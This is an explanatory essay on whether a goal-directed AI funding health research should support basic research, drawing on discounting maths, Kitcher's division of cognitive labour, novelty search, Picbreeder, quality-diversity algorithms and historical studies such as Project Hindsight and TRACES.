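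The instruction to improve human lives doesn't include a time horizon or a discount rate, so two equally capable systems with identical beliefs about science could make opposite choices. There's a case for a rate near zero, since a healthy year in 2070 matters as much to the person living it as one in 2030 does. But some discounting accounts for risk. A 3% chance each year that a discovery becomes worthless, for example because another laboratory makes it first, has almost the same effect as a 3% discount rate.

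Faster research would strengthen the case. If AI shortened the wait from 15 years to 5, the programme's value over 50 years, at a 5% discount rate, would rise from 8.4 units to 14.7.

### Why it pays to spread the money

A single programme with a 5% chance of success will probably fail, but if ten such programmes have independent chances, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten use the same approach and so succeed or fail together, the probability remains 5%.

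Most real projects are neither independent nor identical. Suppose ten projects rest on one assumption about a disease. The assumption has a 10% chance of being true, and if it is true, each project has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now only about 10%. This shared risk is perhaps the best reason for a health system to fund research outside medicine. Projects that aim directly at a disease tend to rely on the current theory of that disease, so they may all fail if it is wrong. A project on deep-sea microbes would probably fail for different reasons. But a system could get much of this benefit while staying on the direct path, by funding treatments based on several competing theories.

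The number of programmes worth funding is also limited. If the system can use only one success, each extra programme matters only when all the others fail. With a 50-year horizon and a 3% discount rate, the first programme is worth 14.4 units, the eighth 10.1 and the ninth 9.6. Since each costs 10 units, the system should fund eight.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher showed that it can be right to put effort into an approach even when everyone agrees that another is better. He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess at its structure and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses them, and they still haven't solved the problem.

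In the model behind the story, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it, quickly at first and then more slowly:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here *n* is the number of workers, pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to effort. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. If there are *N* workers in total, the best number to assign to the stronger method is

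n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Some effort should go to the weaker method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

The same calculation applies to the budget if 100 units of money replace the workers. Suppose that, with unlimited effort, X-rays would have a 60% chance of success and model building a 30% chance, and that *k* is 0.05. The best split is then 57 units for X-rays and 43 for model building, which gives an 83% chance of finding the structure, compared with 60% if all the money goes to X-rays. If model building had only a 5% chance, it should still get 25 units, but this would raise the overall chance only from 60% to 62%. It should get nothing only if its chance were below about 0.4%.

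A central planner with good estimates could choose the best split. Kitcher imagines such a planner as a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all of science, and an AI that controls the whole budget would be in much the same position. Independent scientists may need another incentive. Kitcher shows that selfish chemists who only want to win a prize can do better than high-minded ones, because some will leave a crowded method for one with fewer competitors. With the figures above, they would settle at about 72 units of effort on X-rays and 28 on models, for an 81% chance of success. An AI-run system could end up like the chemists who all chose X-rays if its principals divided the money among a hundred copies of one model and each copy picked the most promising method by the same reasoning.

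In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if everyone had given up on it.

Choosing between theories like these adds a complication, because working on a false theory may achieve nothing. In Kitcher's simplified version, one of two theories is true, and their probabilities, q₁ and q₂, are close to equal. Dividing the effort is better if

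p u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) u₁

where *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it. The value of having put everyone on the true theory from the start is u₁, and u₂ is the smaller value of dividing the effort and settling the dispute later. If the probabilities are 55% and 45% and *p* is 50%, dividing is better as long as u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. But if the world needs results immediately, u₁ is large compared with u₂, and it may be better to back the favourite. A system told to save as many lives as possible within ten years could be in that position.

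Splitting can also fail when a method needs a critical mass of workers. Kitcher considers a second kind of curve, in which early effort achieves little, later effort achieves a lot, and progress then levels off. If the whole workforce can join the stronger method before progress levels off, everyone should work on that method. Particle physics, which depends on complete accelerators, may have a curve like this.

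Kitcher's chemists also had the advantage of knowing what they were looking for. His worked-out cases all involve choices within one field. He places these below larger problems, such as how to divide effort among fields and how much society should spend on science. To include cosmology in the same calculation, the system would need a curve relating spending on cosmology to healthy years of life, and nobody has one.

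### Exploring for a while, then stopping

A system that funds many approaches will learn that some work better than others. It then has to decide when to stop trying new ones and concentrate on the best it has found. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

In *PrimeScientist*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built this trade-off into a research agent. The agent keeps a tree of research plans and repeatedly chooses between testing a new plan and developing variations on one it has already tested. Both draw on a single budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The probability of selecting a tested branch is proportional to the branch's average score raised to a power. That power is 1 divided by the share of the budget that remains, capped at 10.

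Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The agent picks the better branch 67% of the time with its full budget left, 80% with half left, 94% with a quarter left, and 99.9% with a tenth left. Yu and colleagues explain that an early attempt can inform many later ones, while an attempt near the end leaves few chances to use what it reveals. A short horizon counts against basic research for the same reason.

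Across 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist's average reward was 10.3% higher than that of AutoResearch, an agent that always builds on its current line of work. It also made 50.6% fewer attempts within the same token budget. Yu and colleagues found that its rule for selecting plans beat greedy and random selection, as well as versions of the rule that did not adjust to the remaining budget. This is good evidence that exploration helps an agent achieve a stated goal. But people wrote the rule, and the agent explored only within the direct path, because every plan aimed at the score for a task that someone had already chosen.

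A system that received 100 new units every year would not run down its budget like this, so it would have more reason to keep exploring. But if it expected its principals to replace it in five years and counted only results from its own time in charge, its situation would be more like PrimeScientist's when it has almost run out of tokens.

Some people think intelligence brings curiosity, which would keep a system exploring whatever its instructions were. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, reject this view in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They accept that an effective mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand, but deny that it has to enjoy doing so, because it could calculate the value of information instead.

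Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that curiosity can lead to discoveries that calculation would miss. Someone might dig up an odd patch of dirt out of pure curiosity and find buried treasure, even though nothing suggested that the patch was important. They reply that people's sense of what is worth investigating comes from evolution, which favoured instincts that tended to help. A different kind of mind could study past cases in which curiosity led to something useful and form the general idea of information that turns out to be useful for reasons nobody could foresee. It might then decide to investigate every strange squawk in the bathroom, but discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort, and adjust this policy as it learned what worked.

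Such a mind might even do better than human curiosity. People long found it satisfying to explain lightning as the anger of Thor, while students today are often bored by the mathematics of the real, far more useful explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. In their view, it would have no more reason to add a love of discovery than a person has to take a drug that makes opening car doors delightful, since enjoying the task wouldn't help the person get where they're going.

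The case for funding basic research holds only up to a point. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy over a million years, trying every plausible kind without repeating a recipe, until it expected almost nothing from further improvements. Along the way it would investigate every technology with even a slight chance of helping. It would then turn all the other galaxies into its favourite cheesecake and eat that forever, with no reason to investigate anything again.

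A health system on this model might fund whale research for decades, if whales offered some chance of a medical discovery, and then stop completely. Anyone who valued knowledge of whales for its own sake would benefit by luck, and only while the exploration lasted. In practice it could last a very long time. The cheesecake example requires tastiness to stay the same once learned, whereas bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and new viruses appear. A system trying to keep people healthy would have to keep learning in some fields for as long as such changes continued.

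Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not a certain one. They allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An earlier forum post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, drew the same distinction between curious behaviour and curiosity as something people value. Readers disagreed about it in the comments. One argued that curiosity is useful only under certain conditions, including a life long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old. AI systems that share their experience with one another might need very little curiosity. Another reader expected powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default, since such drives are an effective way to train a mind that can't yet plan its own learning.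 If that reader is right, a system could keep funding basic research even after calculating that it should stop.

### Estimating the value of something unknown

The results of all these calculations can depend heavily on the assumed probability of success. With a 50-year horizon and a 3% discount rate, the 10-unit programme is worth funding if its chance of success is above about 3.5%. With a 5% discount rate, the threshold is about 6%. It's hard to see how anyone could know whether a programme in number theory had a 3% or a 6% chance of making medical research a fifth more productive.

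A capable system could estimate the value of a type of research instead of a single project. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the textbook calculation adds up the benefits of specific answers, but that a mind could also reason about how often a broad type of information proves useful, as the mind in their example would judge patches of soil in general. An insurer similarly prices fire cover without knowing which houses will burn.

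That would take a lot of data, however. Suppose 5 of 100 comparable past programmes had succeeded. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 11%. At a 3% discount rate, the next programme could then be worth anything from 6 to 32 units, and it costs 10. With 50 successes in 1,000 programmes, the interval would narrow to between about 4% and 6.5%, and the system could fund the next one with some confidence. But historians would first have to find 1,000 comparable programmes and decide which later benefits to credit to each.

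Kitcher faces a similar objection, that real scientists don't know the probabilities in the model. The reply is that these probabilities are idealised versions of rough judgments scientists already make, for example that too many people are using one method, or that another needs more people to have a chance. This defence is reasonable when the choice is between two ways of finding a molecule's structure, but weaker when it is between cosmology and malaria research, because nobody has much experience of comparing those by their effect on years of healthy life.

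A deeper difficulty with Good's theorem is that the agent in the proof uses the experiment to choose from a fixed list of acts, while basic research often adds acts to the list. Before anyone discovered X-rays, no doctor could have included X-raying a broken arm among the options to compare. Having more options doesn't make an ideal agent worse off, so the new acts can only add to the value of research, but the agent can't work out how much an act would add if it can't yet describe that act.

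An honest system might therefore give only a range for the chance, from 0.1% to 10%, instead of a single probability. At a 3% discount rate over 50 years, the programme would then be worth between 0.3 and 29 units. The system would reject it if it judged by the worst case and fund it if it judged by the best. Even gathering free information becomes harder to defend. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

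A very capable system would avoid some of this uncertainty because it could foresee uses that people miss, as with the antibiotic from the deep-sea vent. The uncertainty would remain for work whose uses the system couldn't foresee either. Some critics think such work leads to the most important discoveries, based partly on experiments with novelty search, an algorithm that rewards new behaviour instead of progress towards a goal.

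The system could also try to learn the probability by funding basic research and seeing what happened. That works well for PrimeScientist, which gets a score after every attempt, but in the budget example the first result wouldn't arrive for 15 years. If the system began with an estimate of 2% when the true figure was 5%, it would calculate that, at a 3% discount rate, the programme wasn't worth its cost. It would then never fund the programme, and might never get evidence that its estimate was too low.

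## The case that pursuing a goal misses the best discoveries

The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think the steps that lead to an ambitious goal usually look nothing like the goal, so anyone who judges each step by how much closer it seems to bring them will discard the steps they need. On this view, a system that underfunds basic research needs more than better estimates of the benefits. Stanley and Lehman developed the idea through experiments with evolving computer programs, and their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* extends it to science, education and art. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of someone trying to build a computer a thousand years ago, who would probably not have started by studying vacuum tubes, though these were an important step towards the first computer.

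### Deceptive objectives

An objective is deceptive if pursuing it leads a search away from what would achieve it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that holds a person's fingers tighter the harder they pull. To get free, the person has to push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. Someone who judged every movement by how far their fingers had come out would stay stuck.

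Searches usually fail in this way at a local optimum, a point where every small change looks worse although something much better exists further away. Lehman and Stanley work with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm of this kind will not solve it in a reasonable time by following the objective.

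This definition identifies a problem as deceptive only after attempts to solve it fail, so it can't show in advance whether curing Alzheimer's disease is deceptive. The claim that ambitious goals tend to be deceptive is a separate hypothesis. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) supports it partly with an example from natural evolution. Humans barely resemble their flatworm ancestors, so a breeder trying to produce humans would have had no reason to keep the flatworms.

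### Novelty search

If progress towards the goal is a poor guide, a search needs something else to follow. Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving in new ways:

1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behaviour, such as where a robot ends up.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared.
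3. Score the candidate by its average distance from these neighbours.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next generation from the highest scorers, and start again.

In symbols, the novelty of candidate *x* is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is its *i*th nearest neighbour and the sum runs over the *k* nearest. Suppose *k* is 2. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, 1 and 3 steps from its nearest neighbours, scores 2. Another that stops in an empty part of the maze, 20 and 30 steps from its nearest neighbours, scores 25 and is more likely to reproduce, even if the first robot was much closer to the exit. The algorithm checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, so that it knows when to stop, but it gives no credit for getting close.

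Lehman and Stanley expect this to produce more complex behaviour over time. A two-legged robot that has to do something new will at first fall over in different ways. Once it has used up the simple ways of falling, it can do something new only by staying upright for longer, and eventually by walking.

They tested the algorithm on simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. One version bred the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. Another bred those whose robots finished furthest from where others had finished. A third chose parents at random. The algorithm was otherwise the same. The harder maze had dead ends that brought robots close to the goal, while the real route first led well away from it.

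| How the algorithm chose parents | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The goal-driven version succeeded three times in the hard maze, or four according to a later passage in the paper, but either way it did no better than chance. It always succeeded in the medium maze, but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

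The winning version still depended partly on the goal. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by its final position because the aim in a maze is to reach a position. When they used the robot's distance from the goal instead, robots in quite different places could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Anyone using the method on medical research would have to decide what makes two research results different, and a poor choice could ruin the search.

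### The Picbreeder images

Stanley's other main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. It showed each visitor 15 images, each drawn by a small neural network, and the visitor picked one or more to be the parents of the next 15. Visitors could also publish their images and breed from one another's. The site had no overall goal, but visitors bred images of butterflies, cars, faces and a skull. The skull's ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

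Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to re-evolve six Picbreeder images with the same software. This time a program chose the parents by how closely they matched the target image. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs |
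|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The skull first appeared after 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images. Each failed attempt to evolve it again went through 4.5 million images.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a stricter way of comparing images would have made the program's results worse. For roughly the first seven generations, the ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a program that judged likeness better would have rejected them even more firmly. People who set out to breed a particular image also found Picbreeder frustrating, which suggests that visitors did not succeed simply because they had better judgment than a program.

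Part of the failure came from the search method, though. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced a skull that looked identical to the original using gradient descent. This is the standard way to train neural networks, and it repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its error. The reproduction still depended on the earlier discovery, because Kumar and colleagues used a rearranged version of the structure that Picbreeder had evolved, and training failed on the raw structure.

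Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley and Lehman, also found that the two networks drew the skull in very different ways. The Picbreeder network used the same information for both sides of the face, and changing one of its connections could open the mouth or make the skull wink. Changing connections in the trained network only distorted the picture. The researchers suspect that networks trained towards a fixed target are harder to build on, though their evidence comes mostly from a few small images.

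Gradient descent also had the advantage of a finished picture of the skull to copy, whereas medical researchers have no picture of an Alzheimer's cure to compare each attempt with.

### Useless knowledge and central planning

People who ran or worked in research institutions had made similar arguments long before these experiments. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Abraham Flexner, who led the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientific worker in the world. Eastman chose the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi, and Flexner answered that Marconi had added only the last technical detail. He gave the real credit to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the mathematics of electromagnetism, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves, and said that neither had cared whether the work was useful.

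Another of Flexner's examples is closer to the goal of healthy years. As a student in Strasbourg, Paul Ehrlich neglected dissection and spent long hours at the microscope, covering a desk with spots of coloured dye. When a professor asked what the colours were for, Ehrlich said he was just trying things out. Ehrlich's stains later helped scientists tell bacteria apart, and hospitals came to use them daily to examine blood.

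Flexner admitted that giving scientists this much freedom would waste money and support "some harmless cranks", but considered the waste in bacteriology trivial compared with the field's benefits. Some of his examples involved research with a practical aim. Louis Pasteur drew general scientific conclusions from problems with beer and grapevines, and the discoverers of insulin applied existing knowledge to diabetes. Flexner also thought that a new scientific fact, like a symphony, was justified whether or not it ever proved useful. An AI that counted only healthy years of life could accept everything he said about Ehrlich and still reject this last point.

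Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argues in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that no central authority could direct science well. He imagines a group of helpers finishing a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few will fit together. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, everyone else can look for the next step it makes possible. If one person directed all their moves, the group could achieve no more than that person could alone. Scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading one another's results and choosing their own problems.

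An AI that controlled the whole budget would be such a central authority, but Polanyi's argument assumes a human director who understands only a tiny part of science. An AI that could read every paper and run thousands of copies of itself would be less limited. It could also keep control of the money while letting its copies choose their own problems, with something like the jigsaw players' freedom.

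Polanyi's other argument, that nobody can foresee the uses of research, is harder for an AI to answer. In January 1945 Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel when someone asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because physicists at Los Alamos had already been working on the bomb for nearly two years, so people had foreseen this use but kept it secret. Polanyi's stronger point is that Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb when starting work on relativity, because the bomb depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that nobody had yet made. Polanyi concludes that people can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

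Polanyi also describes a milder attempt at coordination. In 1945 a committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, for lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list, found it vague and trivial, and reports that the exercise had almost no effect. One unsuccessful committee is weak evidence that central direction can't work. Polanyi also thought funders should shift money towards the scientists and subjects that other scientists judged most promising, rather than spread it evenly.

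### Hindsight and open ground

Stories like Flexner's leave out the students who played with dyes and discovered nothing. To know whether undirected research is a good investment, a funder would need to know how often it fails. Picbreeder has the same problem on a smaller scale, because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from images that people had already found. They acknowledge that evolution had produced the skull only once and had shown no tendency to do so again. They answer that people should judge a process like Picbreeder by how regularly it produces interesting images, whatever they are.

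That standard suits a website better than a health system, which needs discoveries that keep people well. Suppose a directed programme has a 10% chance of finding a certain cure, and undirected research would make 1,000 discoveries for the same money. If one in 500 of those helped people as much as the cure, undirected research would be worth two cures on average, 20 times as much as the directed programme. At one in 50,000, it would be worth only a fifth as much as the directed programme, and at one in 10,000 the two would be equal. We can't learn the real fraction from experiments with mazes and skulls.

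Novelty search can also fail when there are many useless ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could leave and keep going across empty ground. A robot could then be new by heading off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly different from the goal-driven version's 2. Research also offers many ways to do something new and learn little, such as counting the grains of sand on one beach after another, and a system that rewarded novelty alone could fund them.

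Novelty search also needs many trials. Even in the closed version of the hard maze, successful runs took about 35,000 trials on average. That is easy with simulated robots, but no funder could run 35,000 clinical trials to see which were interesting. The results therefore apply better to research that a computer can test cheaply, such as the design of algorithms.

A recent experiment of that kind gave mixed results. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used language models to design programs for a hard logic problem. In some runs the models could revise the scores used to judge the programs, while in others they had to use a fixed score written by an expert. All runs started with a program that could solve problems with 453 variables. One run with the fixed score reached 2,560 variables, the best result, but another with the same settings got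 stuck at 640. Two runs with evolving scores reached 1,280 and 1,810. A good fixed objective can work very well, but two runs of each kind are too few to show which approach is more reliable. Even the runs with evolving scores had a goal that people had set in advance, which was to solve larger problems.

A more basic objection is that a system with a fixed goal could use novelty search. Lehman and Stanley measured success in the maze by whether a robot reached the goal. Novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, compared with 3 for the search that rewarded progress toward the goal. Given these results, a system whose only goal was to get through the maze should choose novelty search. The experiments are evidence against judging every step by its apparent progress, but they don't show that having a goal is a mistake.

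Still, the method would be harder to adopt than to agree with. The system would have to fund work for years while its own estimates showed no progress, and its principals would have to let it. If they judged its budget each year by the healthy years of life gained, they could push it back to the direct path even though it still favored the other method.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods are a compromise between novelty search and ordinary optimisation. They look for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, starts with a grid whose axes describe features of a solution. Someone designing antibiotics might use the size of the molecule and the part of the bacterium it attacks. As *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, the algorithm places a few starting solutions in the grid, then repeatedly picks one, modifies it, scores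 the result and works out which cell it belongs in. The new solution goes into that cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution.

Suppose three cells hold antibiotics with scores of 90, 60 and 30. A new candidate that scores 40 is kept if it belongs in an empty cell, while one that scores 85 is rejected if it belongs in the same cell as the 90. The weaker drug is kept because it is the best of its kind so far and may lead to something better. *GAE* (2026) describes a common measure of the whole collection, the sum of the scores in all occupied cells. Adding the weaker drug raises that sum from 180 to 220.

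Unlike Kitcher's model, MAP-Elites needs no estimates of success at the start, only a way to score each solution once it exists.

Several systems for automated discovery now use these methods. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to improve algorithms for cosmology, describes quality diversity as a core component of systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program for evolving code. *GAE* applies it to scientific discovery through a similar system called OpenEvolve. A language model receives a program from the grid, along with some of the best programs found so far, and writes a modified version. Several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, which helps keep them from all settling on the same idea too early. *DEI* (2026) uses a grid to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory.

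The grid keeps variety only along axes that someone has chosen. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) notes that expert users define these axes. That is a serious limit if the best discoveries are ones nobody had thought to look for. The opinion essay *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised* (Springer Nature Communities) argues that surprising results often mean that a search space lacks a dimension, and that automated laboratories tend to discard them as noise. It recommends running some deliberately less efficient experiments that preserve anomalies.

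A growing collection may not become more varied, even along the chosen axes. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations with language models, the archive kept growing, but its diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because the language model that screened entries for novelty accepted ideas that differed in detail but stayed within the range already covered.

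High diversity scores can mislead too. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replacing the human visitors with an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a measure of how widely the published images ranged in meaning, human visitors had scored 0.730, the model scored 0.696, and random choice scored 0.692. The model often published dozens of minor variations on the same image. When the researchers gave the model 1,000 personalities, its score rose to 0.734, slightly above the human score, but 10–20% of the images were then noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. If similar models chose research topics, a funder who rewarded them for diversity might get topics that nobody could make sense of.

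The system with 100 units could use a grid with one cell for each field and fund the best project in each cell. Its agenda would then be diverse even if its only goal was healthy years. But it would still need a way to choose between projects in the same cell. If it scored cosmology projects by the healthy years they were likely to add, they would all score close to zero, and it couldn't tell a good telescope from a bad one. It would have to judge them by cosmologists' standards, which is roughly how Polanyi thought science already worked.

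## Does improving lives depend on research with no use in view?

If an AI's goal is to give people more healthy years, whether it should fund research with no use in view depends partly on how often such research has led to better treatments. Researchers have tried to answer this question since the 1960s, and their estimates of undirected research's contribution to useful inventions range from 0.3% to about 70%.

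### The case for steering research towards problems

In *Saving Science*, a 2016 essay in The New Atlantis, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues that science advances fastest, and does society the most good, when someone steers it towards solving problems. He calls the opposite view a "beautiful lie" and blames Vannevar Bush, who ran American research during the Second World War, for it. In 1945 Bush urged the government to fund scientists who followed their own curiosity. Yet his wartime organisation had produced the atomic bomb, and advances in radar and the mass production of antibiotics, by telling scientists what the country needed.

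Most of Sarewitz's evidence comes from the US Department of Defense. The first digital computer cost about $500,000, calculated the paths of artillery shells and had no immediate commercial use, so hardly anyone but the military would have bought it. Early jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours, but the Air Force and Navy paid for decades of improvements because they wanted faster planes. Of 13 areas of technology that made the iPhone possible, Sarewitz traces 11 to military investment.

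His medical example is the breast cancer drug Herceptin. In 1992 Congress gave the Army $210 million for breast cancer research, and the Army let patients help choose the projects. One early grant supported Dennis Slamon's work on a targeted therapy, which reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had turned down several times. That work led directly to Herceptin.

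But a clear goal wasn't always enough. Fran Visco, the patient advocate who helped start the programme, complained that it had too little to show for the roughly $2 billion it had received. Sarewitz thinks the Army lacked the control over companies and laboratories that the military had when it developed jet engines.

The US government set a target for Covid-19 vaccines and companies met it in under a year, which also seems to support the direct path. But scientists had already spent more than a decade developing the mRNA technology behind some of the vaccines, as the physician Emilia Javorsky pointed out in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology. Much of that earlier work was aimed at medical uses, so it is better evidence for starting early than for funding research with no use in view.

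Sarewitz would keep fundamental science. The military paid for a lot of it, in fields from high-energy physics to molecular biology, because its engineers kept running into things they didn't understand. A health system that followed his advice would study how cells repair DNA if not knowing this was holding up a cancer drug, but it would have no reason to fund cosmology.

His evidence against undirected science is weaker. One of his main examples is research on Alzheimer's disease in mice, which don't naturally develop it. Regulators approved one of the 244 Alzheimer's compounds that reached human trials between 2002 and 2012. But the scientists who developed those compounds were trying to treat a disease, so they had a use in view. Their failure shows the risk of relying on a poor proxy, in this case mice, and an AI that takes the direct path could make the same mistake.

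The blog post *Science needs saving from The New Atlantis* (2016) answers Sarewitz with rapamycin, a drug that came from soil collected on Easter Island in the 1960s and now matters to research on cancer and ageing. This example is also mixed, because the scientists who isolated rapamycin worked for a drug company and were screening soil for antibiotics. They were looking for one use and found another. Both sides can keep producing examples like these, so several teams tried counting instead.

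### Tracing inventions back to their sources

*Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Defense Department's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, was the first large attempt to trace improvements in technology back to research. Teams of specialists examined 20 weapons systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a cargo plane. They compared most of them with older equipment that did the same job, then identified the research behind each improvement. They found 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

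Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science. Nearly 95% of the events began with a recognised military need.

The method made a low figure almost certain because the teams looked only at work done after 1945 and counted only what was new in the later system. This excluded any knowledge that both generations of equipment used. James Clerk Maxwell's equations, to which Flexner gave much of the credit for radio, would score zero in a comparison of two radars, although nobody could have designed either radar without them. The method also weighted every event equally, so the transistor counted for no more than a small improvement to a torpedo.

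Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not cast doubt on undirected science over 50 years or more, and that this science mostly reached engineers in condensed form, through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. According to the Hindsight report, basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapons system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study that starts in 1945 and ends with equipment from the 1950s and 1960s would miss much of the slower research.

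In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets". Scientists attacked the Hindsight study, and AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reports that even federal research officials doubted it had any direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, still recommended "vigorous support of a broad program of basic research". That is striking given the board's practical mission, though a task force on basic research policy may have been sympathetic from the start.

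The next study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), was done for the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. It traced the history of five civilian innovations, going back as far as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), and matrix isolation (a way for chemists to trap unstable molecules). About 70% of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. About 20% were research for a particular kind of application, and 10% were development.

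TRACES also recorded when the events happened, so its data can be used to estimate what a study covering fewer years would have found. About 30% of the non-mission events came more than 30 years before the innovation, 70% more than 20 years before and 85% more than 10 years before. For research with an application in view, the figures were 22%, 38% and 62%. The table assumes that all the development work took place in the ten years before the innovation.

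| How far back the study looks | Non-mission share of events |
|---|---|
| No limit | 70% |
| 30 years | 66% |
| 20 years | 48% |
| 10 years | 37% |

The look-back period matters, since cutting it to ten years almost halves the share. But even with a 20-year limit, the share is 48%, compared with 0.3% in Hindsight. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study counted. TRACES started from whole inventions, while Hindsight started from improvements to existing equipment. Each TRACES team was also largely free to decide what counted as non-mission research. Both sponsors had an interest in the outcome, since the National Science Foundation had to justify spending on basic research and the Defense Department wanted better weapons for its money.

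In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published *The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*. They worried that politicians would apply lessons from missiles to medicine. With the help of physicians and specialists, they chose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years. They examined about 4,000 articles to find the key research behind those advances. They set no limit on how far back they looked, and their history of the electrocardiogram begins with ancient observations of electricity.

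They found that 62% of the key articles reported basic research and 41% were not clinically oriented when the scientists did the work. People usually quote the higher figure, but it includes studies of how the body works by scientists who had a disease in mind. At least 21% of the key articles must have been both basic and clinically oriented, so 41% is the better estimate for research with no use in view, though it may be a little low. *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, notes that an animal study of a basic question counted as clinical if it mentioned a disease in passing.

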